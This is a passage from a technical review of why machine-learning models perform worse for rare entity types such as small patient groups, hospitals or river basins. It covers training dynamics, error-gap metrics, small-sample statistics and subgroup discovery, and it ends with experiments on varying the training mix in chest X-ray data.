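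Riley and colleagues apply the method to ethnic groups in a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care. In their data, 72% of patients are White and about 2% are Asian. If ethnicity is a predictor, the standard minimum is 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. The expected 95% interval then has these average widths:

| Group | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| White | 13 |
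| Black | 24 |
| Hispanic | 29 |
| Asian | 35 |
| All patients | 17 |

An Asian patient's estimate might have an interval from 10% to 45%. The overall average of 17 points does not show this because most patients are White.

If the model leaves ethnicity out, the difference almost vanishes. With 511 patients, the minimum for that smaller model, the average interval is 17 points wide for both White and Asian patients. The estimates are then equally precise for both groups, but they may be less accurate for Asian patients. If ethnicity affects risk in ways that the other predictors miss, the model is biased for the small groups, and the intervals do not include that bias because their calculation assumes that the chosen model is correct. Developers therefore face the same choice between bias and variance as with the intercept of type B. Rolf and colleagues also saw signs of this, finding that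 errors for groups with a small share could rise more steeply when the model's inputs included group attributes. A larger sample eases the problem, and Riley and colleagues are much less concerned about the full data set of 20,413 patients, which includes 508 Asian patients.

### Why early updates mostly fit the common type

So far the model has been the one with the lowest training error. Developers usually reach a neural network's parameters by gradient descent, which begins with arbitrary values and improves them in many small steps. Each step is

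$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L_g$ is the direction in which type $g$'s error rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The step size $\eta$ is a small number that the developer chooses.

At the start the model fits neither type, so both gradients are typically large. With shares of 90% and 10% and gradients of similar length, the common type contributes about nine times as much to the step. If both types need the same change, the rare type benefits too. If they need opposite changes, the step reduces the common type's error and raises the rare type's. As the model fits the common type better, that type's gradient shrinks and the rare type has more influence on the step's direction. The rare type's gradient is still multiplied by the small factor $w_g$, so its error falls slowly.

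Suppose the model in the two-slope example has a separate slope for each type, so it can fit both exactly (2 for A and 1 for B). If both slopes start at zero and $\eta = 0.1$, each training step multiplies the remaining error in a type's slope by $1 - 2\eta w_g$, which is 0.82 for A and 0.98 for B. A's slope comes within 1% of its target after 24 steps, and B's after 228. At step 24, the mean squared error is 0.0003 for A and 0.38 for B, but the average over all records has fallen by 99%, from 3.7 to 0.04, so a developer who watches only the average might well stop training then.

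### How close the full solution is to ignoring the rare type

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, study the same problem for models in general, including neural networks. They write the training error as

$$L = L_{\text{com}} + L_{\text{rare}},$$

where each part already includes its type's share. They then compare a solution for all the data with a "stereotypical" one, which minimises $L_{\text{com}}$ alone and so ignores the rare type.

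Their main assumption is that the rare type has little influence anywhere in the region they consider, so that the gradient and the curvature of $L_{\text{rare}}$ never exceed a small number $m$. They also assume that $L_{\text{com}}$ has no nearly flat directions around its solutions: its curvature there is at least $\kappa$ in every direction, and $m$ is much smaller than $\kappa$. Finally, the curvature must not change too abruptly. Under these conditions every stereotypical solution has exactly one full-data partner, and the distance between their parameters is at most

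$$\frac{4m}{\kappa}.$$

In the two-slope example, the corresponding solutions were 2 and 1.9. For linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues show that the distance between the solutions depends on how much each type's inputs vary as well as on its number of records. A type with few records but highly variable inputs can still move the solution far.

The same assumptions explain why most updates fit the common type. A small step that lowers $L$ also lowers $L_{\text{com}}$ if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which means that their inner product is positive. That product is

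$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla L_{\text{com}} = \|\nabla L_{\text{com}}\|^2 + \nabla L_{\text{rare}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{com}} \;\ge\; \|\nabla L_{\text{com}}\|\,\big(\|\nabla L_{\text{com}}\| - m\big).$$

It is positive wherever the gradient of $L_{\text{com}}$ is larger than $m$. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the exceptions all lie within $2m/\kappa$ of a point where that gradient is zero. Training on all the data therefore improves predictions for the common type almost everywhere. This is not guaranteed for the rare type, and in linear regression, training can increase its error over a large region.

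Two solutions can have nearly the same parameters but make different predictions for the rare type, and training can take a long time to get from one to the other. Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on the common class alone, then continued on all the data, where the rare class was about 3% of the images. The parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size, but this took 469 epochs (passes through the training data).

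### How much extra training

To get a lower bound on the extra training, Bachoc and colleagues consider an unlucky run that passes exactly through a stereotypical solution on its way to the full one. From there, reducing the remaining distance to a fraction $r$ takes at least

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \log \frac{1}{r}$$

units of training time, where $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of $L$ and one step counts as $\eta$ units. With $\Lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $r = 1\%$, that is about 460 steps.

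The bound is correct, but it hardly explains why a model takes longer to fit *rare* types. The type's share enters it only through a slight effect on $\Lambda$, and the bound would apply equally to a run from any other starting point. The delay in the separate-slopes example is long because only B's records affect B's slope. The theorem on distances excludes that example, because $L_{\text{com}}$ is flat in the direction of B's slope, so $\kappa$ is zero. Adding a penalty on large parameters would make $\kappa$ positive, but the theorem would then require the rare type's influence to be even smaller. The theory therefore doesn't cover parameters that only the rare type uses, where the delay can be longest.

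In the experiments, networks did take longer to learn rare types. Bachoc and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and removed images from one class. With 50 images left, ResNet-18, a standard image network, took almost four times as many epochs to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. With 500 images it took 2.6 times as many, with 1,500 about twice as many, and with 4,000 there was no delay. All seven networks showed this pattern. With 50 images, the ratio was 5.5 for the smallest network and 2.5 for the largest.

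They also found delays in other data. Accuracy on high-earning women, who made up 3% of the census records, took about five times as long to reach 90% as the overall average did. Accuracy on bluish satellite images, also 3% of their data set, took 1.45 times as long. The delay also appeared with AdamW, a training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and with boosted decision trees.

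If the network learned each class through separate parameters, as in the separate-slopes example, a class with a hundredth as many photographs as the others would take about a hundred times as long to learn. The observed delay was far shorter, presumably because the network reuses most of what it learns from the other classes.

The accuracies are mostly measured on the training records, and a network can reach 100% on 50 photographs by memorising them. The results therefore show that training fits rare records late, but they are much weaker evidence about new cases of the same type. Part of the delay may also come from label imbalance, because the rare group in both the photographs and the census records has a rare label. For example, every high-earning woman has the same correct label. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, but warn that very large networks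 may pick up misleading patterns.

### When the favoured type changes during training

A rare type is not always the last to improve. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied a case simple enough to calculate the whole course of training. There are two types, each with normally distributed inputs and its own linear labelling rule. A single linear model learns from both by gradient descent on one new record at a time, without knowing each record's type. The calculation is exact in the limit of very many inputs.

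When both types have inputs centred on zero and their rules are similar, the type whose inputs vary more has the initial advantage. Early steps help both types, since they need nearly the same changes. But a given change in the parameters has a larger effect on predictions when the inputs are large, so that type's error falls faster. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the inputs, and $T$ is the similarity of the two rules (1 if they are identical), then

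$$T\,\frac{s_B}{s_A} \;\le\; \frac{\text{initial speed for B}}{\text{initial speed for A}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{s_B}{s_A}.$$

If $T = 0.9$ and B's inputs vary twice as much as A's, B's error at first falls 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as A's, whatever their shares of the data. If the rules are less alike, the range is wider and the shares can also affect the early speeds.

Late in training the shares do matter, because a single linear model has to compromise between the two rules. Jain and colleagues show that, with small steps, the model ends up closer to the rule of whichever type has the larger product of share and input standard deviation. If A supplies 80% of the records and B's inputs vary twice as much, the products are $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for A and $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ for B. The model improves faster on B at first but ends up closer to A's rule. With this difference in spread,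 the switch happens whenever A's share exceeds two thirds.

Training can also have an earlier phase. If the two types have different average inputs, and most of a type's records have the same label, the model can get many answers right from a record's position in the input space alone. This shortcut initially favours types with a large share of the data, little variation and very uneven labels. The advantage can then pass to the more variable type and back again.

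Jain and colleagues looked for such switches in small neural networks, which their theory does not cover. In one test, a network had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group of digits made up 10% of the images, but its pixel values varied five times as much as the other group's. Multiplying each group's share of the images by its relative variation gives $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for the small group and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for the large one, so the theory predicts that the small group leads early and falls behind later. The average results over 100 runs matched this prediction.

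They also divided eight CIFAR-10 classes into a brighter and a darker group, using brightness as the counterpart of variance. When the darker group supplied 80% of the images, the network first favoured the brighter group and later the darker one. Error curves for different group shares were almost identical for most of training and separated only near the end.

These tests support the prediction that the favoured type can change, and they use held-out images, unlike most of the accuracies reported by Bachoc and colleagues. But the researchers constructed the groups, and adjusted their brightness or share, to bring out the effect. Neither paper addresses how often it occurs with types such as hospitals or river basins.

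The two papers' findings on longer training also appear to conflict. In Bachoc and colleagues' results, it helps the rare type catch up, while in Jain and colleagues' results, it can increase the common type's advantage. This is probably because the larger networks could eventually fit both types, at least on the training data, so stopping early hurt the rare type. The linear model could not fit both, and more training brought it closer to the share-weighted compromise.

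## Measuring error gaps between entity types

Measuring error separately for each entity type shows differences that an average over all types hides. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different answers about which of two models is better.

### Averages, the worst type and the spread

Suppose a developer tests a model on 950 records of type A and 50 of type B, and the model gets 5% of the type A records and 20% of the type B records wrong. Let $e_g$ be the error rate on type $g$, $n_g$ the number of test records of that type, $N$ the total number of test records and $G$ the number of types.

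| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average over records | $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, e_g$ | 5.75% |
| Average over types | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e_g$ | 12.5% |
| Worst-type error | $\max_g e_g$ | 20% |
| Largest gap | $\max_g e_g - \min_g e_g$ | 15 points |

Suppose type A makes up 95% of records and type B the other 5%, and a model's error is 5% on A and 20% on B. The average error over records depends very little on B. If B's error doubled to 40%, this average would rise by one percentage point, to 6.75%, while the average over types would rise by ten points. But in the average over types, a good result for one type can still offset a bad result for another. Worst-type error prevents this, but it measures only the worst type, so with ten types, nine could get worse without changing it. The gap between A's and B's errors has a different problem, which is that a developer can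 shrink it by making the model worse for A without improving it for B.

It is also possible to average over entities:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_i e_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of entities and $e_i$ the error on entity $i$. The result depends on how the records are spread over sites. If A's records come from 5 large hospitals and B's from 25 clinics with two records each, the average over sites is 17.5%. If A has 19 hospitals and B has one clinic, with 50 records each, it is 5.75%, the same as the average over records.

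The spread of error across $K$ entities or types is often given as a variance,

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (e_k - \bar{e})^2,$$

or as the mean absolute deviation, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |e_k - \bar{e}|$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the $e_k$. Both are zero for a model that is equally bad for everyone, and both rise if the model becomes unusually good for one type.

Hydrologists mostly compute a score for each basin and then summarise the scores. The usual score is the NSE:

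$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}.$$

*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) lists three standard summaries: the median NSE, the mean NSE and the number of basins with a negative NSE. Nearly half the basins could fail completely without changing the median. A single failure can sharply lower the mean, because the NSE has no lower limit. If 99 basins score 0.7 and one scores −50, the mean is 0.19. Counting the basins with a negative NSE avoids both problems but leaves out how bad each failure is.

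The NSE also makes basins hard to compare, because it divides each basin's error by the variance of that basin's own flow. An average squared error of 1 gives an NSE of 0.9 if the river's flow has a variance of 10, and 0 if the variance is 1. Tyralis and Papacharalampous add that squared error and NSE can rank the same models differently.

Pooling the records of several rivers into one NSE is even worse, because the combined score can be higher than any single river's. Two rivers with average flows of 2 and 6, each with a variance of 1 and an average squared error of 0.5, each have an NSE of 0.5. If their records are equally long, their combined flows have a variance of 5, mostly from the difference between the rivers, and the combined NSE is 0.9. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, give a milder example from a single river, where two periods score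 0.77 and 0.75 but the whole record scores 0.80. They prove that the overall NSE can never be lower than the worst part's, although it can be higher than every part's. Dividing all the squared errors by one fixed variance, such as that of the training period, prevents the overall score from exceeding every part's.

### Ranking and calibration

Many models predict a risk, such as a patient's chance of dying. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) measures how well the model ranks people. Within type $g$ it is

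$$\text{AUC}_g = P\big(\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j \mid y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0,\; i, j \in g\big),$$

the chance that a random patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a random survivor of the same type. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Halving every predicted risk in B would not change the AUC within either type, even though doctors would then treat too few B patients. If patients of both types compete for the same beds, B patients would also lose places to healthier A patients, and neither AUC would show this. An AUC computed over all patients includes comparisons between the types, but it mostly reflects the common type.

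Calibration concerns the size of the risks. A model is calibrated within type $g$ if

$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = r,\; g) = r \quad \text{for every predicted risk } r,$$

so that 20% of the B patients with a predicted risk of 20% really do die. This can hold for a model with no ability to tell patients apart. Giving every B patient the average risk for B is perfectly calibrated, and no help in deciding which of them needs intensive care.

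Checking calibration takes a lot of data because each level of risk must be checked on a separate group of patients. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies, and only one directly assessed calibration within subgroups. That study covered more than a million patients and required at least 5,000 in each subgroup.

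### Disparate impact

The disparate impact ratio compares how often a model makes a positive prediction for each type:

$$\text{DI} = \frac{P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid B)}{P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid A)}.$$

Disparate impact is the ratio of the rates at which a model flags two groups. It doesn't measure an accuracy gap because it doesn't use the true outcomes. If a disease affects 20% of type B and 10% of type A, a perfect test has a ratio of 2, while a test that flags a random 10% of each type has a ratio of 1. One study that Tseng and colleagues reviewed reported a ratio of 1.148, so its model flagged one group about 15% more often than the other, which may or may not have been correct. The same study reported a difference of 0.027 in equal opportunity, which does depend on outcomes because it compares the fraction of true cases the model detects in each group. Yfantidou and colleagues' disparate impact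 results for phone and wearable data are therefore not evidence about accuracy.

A model usually cannot equalise all these measures at once. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains that if outcome rates differ between two types, a model that fits each type well will be calibrated for both, but its rates of positive predictions, missed cases and false alarms will generally differ between them.

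### Small test groups

B's error of 20% rests on ten mistakes in 50 records. The usual approximate 95% interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}},$$

or roughly 9% to 31%. For A the interval is 3.6% to 6.4%. Narrowing B's interval to three points either side would take about 680 records from B, which means testing on nearly 14,000 records if B stays at 5% of the test set.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model makes no mistakes on ten records, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, therefore uses a different method to calculate AUC intervals for groups of 50 records or fewer. In simulations of a related measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the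 true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and 95.6% with 200. That study compared the discrimination of two clinical models within each patient subgroup. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for an adequate test, and the subgroup with the largest estimated difference had a very uncertain estimate.

An audit of the overall failure rate gives almost no protection to a small entity type. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, considers a model that fails on 15% of records from a type making up 1% of the population, and on 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, below the permitted 5%, and it passes an audit of 400 records with a probability of 0.849. With 1,600 records it is practically certain to pass, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of an overall rate that is already acceptable. Auditing the small type properly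 would take 31,200 records in total, 312 of them from that type.

Noise also makes types look more different than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest gap, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. All six overstated the true differences on average. For the variance, the amount is exact:

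$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the measured error for group $k$. Imagine 100 groups with 50 test records each and a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The true variance is zero, but the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best and worst groups would typically be some 28 points apart.

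Subtracting the average of the $\sigma_k^2$ corrects the variance, but putting an interval around it is harder. The popular method, the bootstrap, recalculates a number on many random resamples of the test data, and resampling adds more noise to that already in the data. In the simulations with equal groups, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the simple correction. Once Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

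The correction changed the conclusion for a model of American census incomes. Without it, the fraction of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. With it, the intervals for those differences included zero. The model may still perform unequally across groups. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test records, or about 15 people, and a large gap could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

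A gap singled out because it is the largest may be overstated, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it in clinical trials, where researchers who report the subgroup with the most extreme effect overstate that effect, and an ordinary confidence interval contains the true value less often than it should. The simplest remedy is to find the entity type with the highest error on one set of records and measure its error on another.

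Confidence intervals computed from the test set also don't account for variation between training runs. *EvoBench* trained the same LSTM three times from different random starting points, and the model's over-prediction of low flows in arid basins ranged from 8% to 130%. Anyone comparing entity types on a single trained model could mistake this variation for a property of the data.

### How the entities are grouped

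American health records often contain only broad racial categories. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where some patients had reported their race more specifically. The data had four broad groups and 26 narrower ones. Models predicted whether patients would be admitted, need critical care or return within 72 hours.

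All three models did worse for Brazilian patients than for the White group in which they were classified. The hospital admission model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five groups recorded as Asian than among the four broad groups. Checking only the broad groups would have missed most of these differences.

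Lum and colleagues would predict some of the extra variation, since the narrower groups are smaller and their estimates therefore noisier. The data include only 250 Cuban patients, for example. But Movva and colleagues also compared each narrow group with its broad group, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. In 34 of 48 combinations of outcome, measure and broad group, at least one narrow group differed significantly from the broad group. So the differences are not all noise, although the number of significant tests does not measure their size.

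Splitting types further eventually leaves too little data. *CarbonSense* (2024), a data set on the exchange of carbon between land and air, has 64 grassland sites but only one site in a deciduous needleleaf forest, so the error for that forest type is the error at one site. Even the grassland sites hardly form a single type, since grasslands in central North America differ considerably from those in Europe or Asia.

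When the data don't include entity type, analysts have to infer it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines a common method that estimates a person's race from their surname and address. The method's AUC was above 0.9 for most groups but 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest. Misclassifying people can substantially bias the estimated error gaps, so the estimates are least trustworthy for the smallest groups, which are already the hardest to measure.

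### Errors that cancel

An average can also look good because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports this in predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. The models produce a set of possible outcomes for each patient, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The percentage of sets that do contain it is the model's *coverage*.

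You and colleagues compared one threshold for all patients with separate thresholds for those who did and did not have a certain measurement on record. Let $e_{hg}$ be the coverage of group $g$ at hospital $h$ minus 90%. Pooling the patients of all hospitals gives the gap

$$\max_g \Big| \sum_h \omega_{hg}\, e_{hg} \Big|,$$

where $\omega_{hg}$ is the fraction of group $g$'s patients who are at hospital $h$. The alternative is to find each hospital's own gap and then average, with hospital weights $w_h$:

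$$\sum_h w_h \max_g |e_{hg}|.$$

If coverage for both groups is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled gap is zero and the within-hospital gap is 10 points.

Pooling has another effect, because it gives more weight to the hospitals where a group is common. With $p_{hg}$ for the group's proportion of patients at hospital $h$ and $\bar{p}_g$ for its overall proportion,

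$$\sum_h \omega_{hg}\, e_{hg} = \sum_h w_h\, e_{hg} + \operatorname{Cov}_w\!\left(\frac{p_{hg}}{\bar{p}_g},\, e_{hg}\right),$$

where $w_h$ is now the hospital's fraction of all patients. Suppose two hospitals are equally large. A group makes up 30% of patients at one, where its coverage is exactly 90%, and 10% at the other, where it is 80%. The average error over hospitals is −5 points, but the pooled error is only −2.5 points because three quarters of the group are at the better hospital.

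The table gives the change in the gap, in percentage points, from using separate thresholds. Negative numbers mean that separate thresholds helped.

| Model | Patients pooled | Same hospital weights for both groups | Gap found within each hospital first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.08 | −1.78 | −0.72 |
| Boosted trees | −0.52 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Neural network | −1.24 | −0.77 | −0.07 |

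For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the benefit disappears once errors at different hospitals can't cancel out. For boosted trees, the benefit reverses earlier, as soon as both groups get the same hospital weights. The numbers are small, and the reversal for boosted trees is not statistically significant. The within-hospital gap also uses absolute values, so chance errors always push it up, especially at small hospitals.

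Coverage errors for survivors and for patients who died also cancelled out. With boosted trees and separate thresholds, coverage was 89.5% overall but only 16.1% for patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the overall figure mostly reflected survivors. Multiplying all the predicted odds of death by 4 and resetting the thresholds raised coverage of deaths to 59.3%, while dividing the odds by 4 instead lowered it to 2.4%. The AUC was the same in every case.

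In hydrology, *EvoBench* splits its results by basin type and then by flow level. In arid basins, the LSTM over-predicted low flows by about 219% and under-predicted peaks by about 30%. The NSE squares each error before adding it, so these errors can't cancel in the NSE as *EvoBench* claims, though they would in a measure of average bias. The NSE does lose the direction of the errors and nearly everything about low flows, because the squared errors at the peaks dominate the sum. The overall score also hides differences between models. A transformer (another kind of neural network) under-predicted the same arid low flows by 62%, so the two models would need opposite corrections.

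### Hard cases, bad labels or too few records

A model may do worse on a type because that type's outcomes are noisier, as Chen and colleagues found for men's incomes, or because more of its cases are difficult. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 20% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones, whatever the patient's type. If 30% of type A's cases and 70% of type B's are severe, the mix of cases alone makes the error rate 9.5% for A and 15.5% for B.

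Pfohl and colleagues test for this by weighting the whole test population so that its case mix matches that of one type:

$$T_g = e_g - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(g \mid v_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the error on record $i$, and $v_i$ is what the analyst controls for, such as severity. Records that resemble type $g$ get more weight. In the example, the weighted error is 15.5%, so $T_B$ is zero and severity explains the gap. Controlling for predicted risk instead of severity tests whether patients with the same prediction have the same outcomes in every type.

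One study compared model performance across racial and ethnic groups in American census data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance when the model predicted who earned over $50,000, but less when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, including each person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

The test can fail to distinguish cases that are difficult from cases that are scarce in the training data. Suppose the model errs on severe cases because the training data had so few of them. More examples of them would help B, but $T_B$ is still zero because the model is equally bad at severe cases in both types. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A value of zero means that the gap follows the case mix, but the gap may still have been avoidable.

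Comparing models can help show whether an error gap comes from the model or the data. *EvoBench* treats a weakness as a real failing of data-driven models only if at least two of them share it and a conventional model does acceptably. Its two reference models are HBV, a simple hydrological model fitted to each basin separately, and the National Water Model, a physical model used by American forecasters. The LSTM did worse than HBV on low flows in arid basins, so the data must contain a usable signal that the LSTM missed. The National Water Model under-predicted peaks by about 14%, compared with 30–37% for the LSTM, so better flood forecasts were evidently possible from the same weather data. If every model fails, the measurements may be wrong, or the inputs may lack something that all the models need.

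*EvoBench* also checks the measurements directly. Over many years a river can't carry more water than fell on its basin as rain and snow. If the recorded flow is higher than that, the basin's mapped area may be wrong, or water may be arriving from another basin, and *EvoBench* removes the basin. A long run of identical flows is harder to interpret because it could come from a broken sensor or from a dam releasing water at a steady rate.

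Health records can't be checked against a physical law in this way. If doctors miss an illness more often in one group, a model trained on their diagnoses will reproduce the omissions, and its predictions will look accurate. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error in the observed data without knowing how the bias arose.

None of these tests isolates the effect of an entity type's small share of the training data. Doing so requires an experiment that changes the number of records from that type while keeping the other records fixed.

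### Searching for poorly served types

The methods so far require someone to name the entity types in advance. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe AFISP, a method that looks for them. They tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, including age, sex, illnesses and route of admission.

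AFISP begins by finding the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of patients. With $W$ for the chosen features and $\ell$ for the model's error, it looks for the set of feature values $S$ that solves

$$\max_{S:\; P(W \in S) = \alpha} E[\ell \mid W \in S].$$

Because $S$ depends only on the features, the method can't just pick out the individual patients the model got wrong. Repeating the search for ever smaller fractions of patients gives a curve, along which the AUC fell from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the worst-served 5%. A flat curve would have meant that the 91 features did not reveal any poorly served type.

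Subbaswamy and colleagues then set a minimum acceptable AUC of 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and examined the worst-served 10% of patients, who fell below it. Another algorithm searched for rules that describe these patients using at most three features. Thirteen subgroups passed tests of significance and size. The model performed worst on a subgroup of 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 definitions combined two features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

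SliceFinder, an older method than AFISP, checked all 34,716 subgroups that one or two features can define. It reported 748, including the 13 that AFISP reported, and many of them overlapped heavily. In simulations with one planted subgroup, SliceFinder found it 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%. However, a doctor can realistically review 13 subgroups but not 748, and AFISP is much faster when there are many features.

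The reported p-values look too small. One subgroup has a 95% interval from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the threshold of 0.944, yet its p-value is below 0.0001. This is probably because the test treats 100 bootstrap resamples of the same patients as new data. The winner's curse also applies, because AFISP found the subgroups and measured them on the same hospital stays.

A lower AUC is also partly expected in these subgroups, because several consist entirely of seriously ill people, with sepsis or respiratory failure. Ranking such patients above healthy ones is easy and raises the AUC for the whole hospital, but within the subgroup only the difficult comparisons remain. Retraining with extra records is a better test of whether the model could perform better for these patients, and Subbaswamy and colleagues tried it on one subgroup. The method for finding subgroups also can't detect a type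 that is missing from the test data, and it will have difficulty detecting one with only a handful of patients.

### Matching the measure to the decision

An organisation that wants the fewest mistakes should use the average over records, weighted to match the population it serves. If B makes up 20% of that population but 5% of the test set, the expected error in the opening example is 8% rather than 5.75%.

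When each site depends on its own forecast, as towns along different rivers do, the scores for individual sites and the number of failures are more useful. A regulator that sets a minimum standard for every type needs the error for the worst type, and should look at the upper end of its interval. If the limit is 25% and B's measured error is 20%, with an interval reaching 31%, the test set is too small to tell whether B passes.

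In hydrology, the choice of error measure depends on how the predictions will be used. Bias in total flow matters most for filling a reservoir, while bias at the peaks matters most for flood warnings. A model that scores best on another measure can therefore be a poor choice for flood warnings. In *EvoBench*'s main comparison, the LSTM had a slightly higher median NSE than the National Water Model but under-predicted peaks by more than twice as much.

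A clinic that can treat only its 50 most urgent patients needs a good ranking across all types together. If it instead treats everyone above a fixed risk, calibration near that threshold matters more, and errors far from it may not affect who is treated. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* reports on a study by Madison Coots of Harvard and colleagues that covered heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Risk predictions that ignored race were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, yet taking race into account brought only a small clinical benefit. A large gap in calibration can therefore have little effect on who gets screened.

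Disparate impact suits questions about who receives something, such as whether an app offers coaching to women as often as to men. It cannot show whether the app's predictions are worse for one group than for the other.

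## What changes when the training mix is changed

Like Rolf and colleagues, other researchers have varied the mix of records while keeping the total number fixed, to find out how much of a gap comes from a type's share of the data. Each extra record of type B then replaces one of type A. If accuracy on B stays the same, a record of A was as useful for predicting B as one of B's own. Even then, more data of either type could improve accuracy on B.

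B's accuracy can rise with its share of the training data but still be lower than A's when the shares are equal. It therefore helps to measure both how steeply a type's accuracy changes with its share and how large the gap is at equal shares.

### Men and women in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases from chest X-rays, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images coming from women. Their main source was ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. They gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so label imbalance could not explain the results.

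Models trained on images of one sex did worse on the other. When a sex supplied 25% of the training images, average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced training set, but raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Over that range, images of the other sex were about as useful as more images of the same sex. The drop in performance also appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital.

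Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections. In the NIH data, some patients had a single image and others had as many as 184, so a few people could strongly influence training. The labels were also doubtful, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and could misread "no change from previous" as a healthy result. Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient, choosing one with a disease label where possible. They trained models on data in which 0, 50 or 100% of the patients were women.

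For most combinations of disease and collection, the models did not always do better on the sex with more training images. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they did better on men in the NIH data even when every training image came from a woman, and better on women in CheXpert whatever the mix. Each sex's share of the training images still affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, but it could not account for these gaps.

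Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of where the training images came from, so the cause probably lies in the NIH images or their labels. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs in an X-ray, but it is an unlikely explanation. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image did not close the gap, and a fixed anatomical difference would hardly make models more accurate for men in one collection and for women in the other.

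*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to one possibility, the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In both collections, its model was more likely to classify a patient as healthy if the image showed no drain. Suppose men with a pneumothorax had drains more often than women in one collection and less often in the other. A model that relied on drains would then detect the condition more often in men in the first collection and in women in the second. Adding images of women would not necessarily correct this.

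### A nearly straight line in anomaly detection

*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more regular effect of a group's share of the training data. An anomaly detector trains only on images of healthy patients and gives a higher score to any image that differs from them. Meissen and colleagues varied the mix by sex and age in ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR (a collection from a Boston hospital), and by race in MIMIC-CXR alone. They kept the number of training images fixed within each comparison and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

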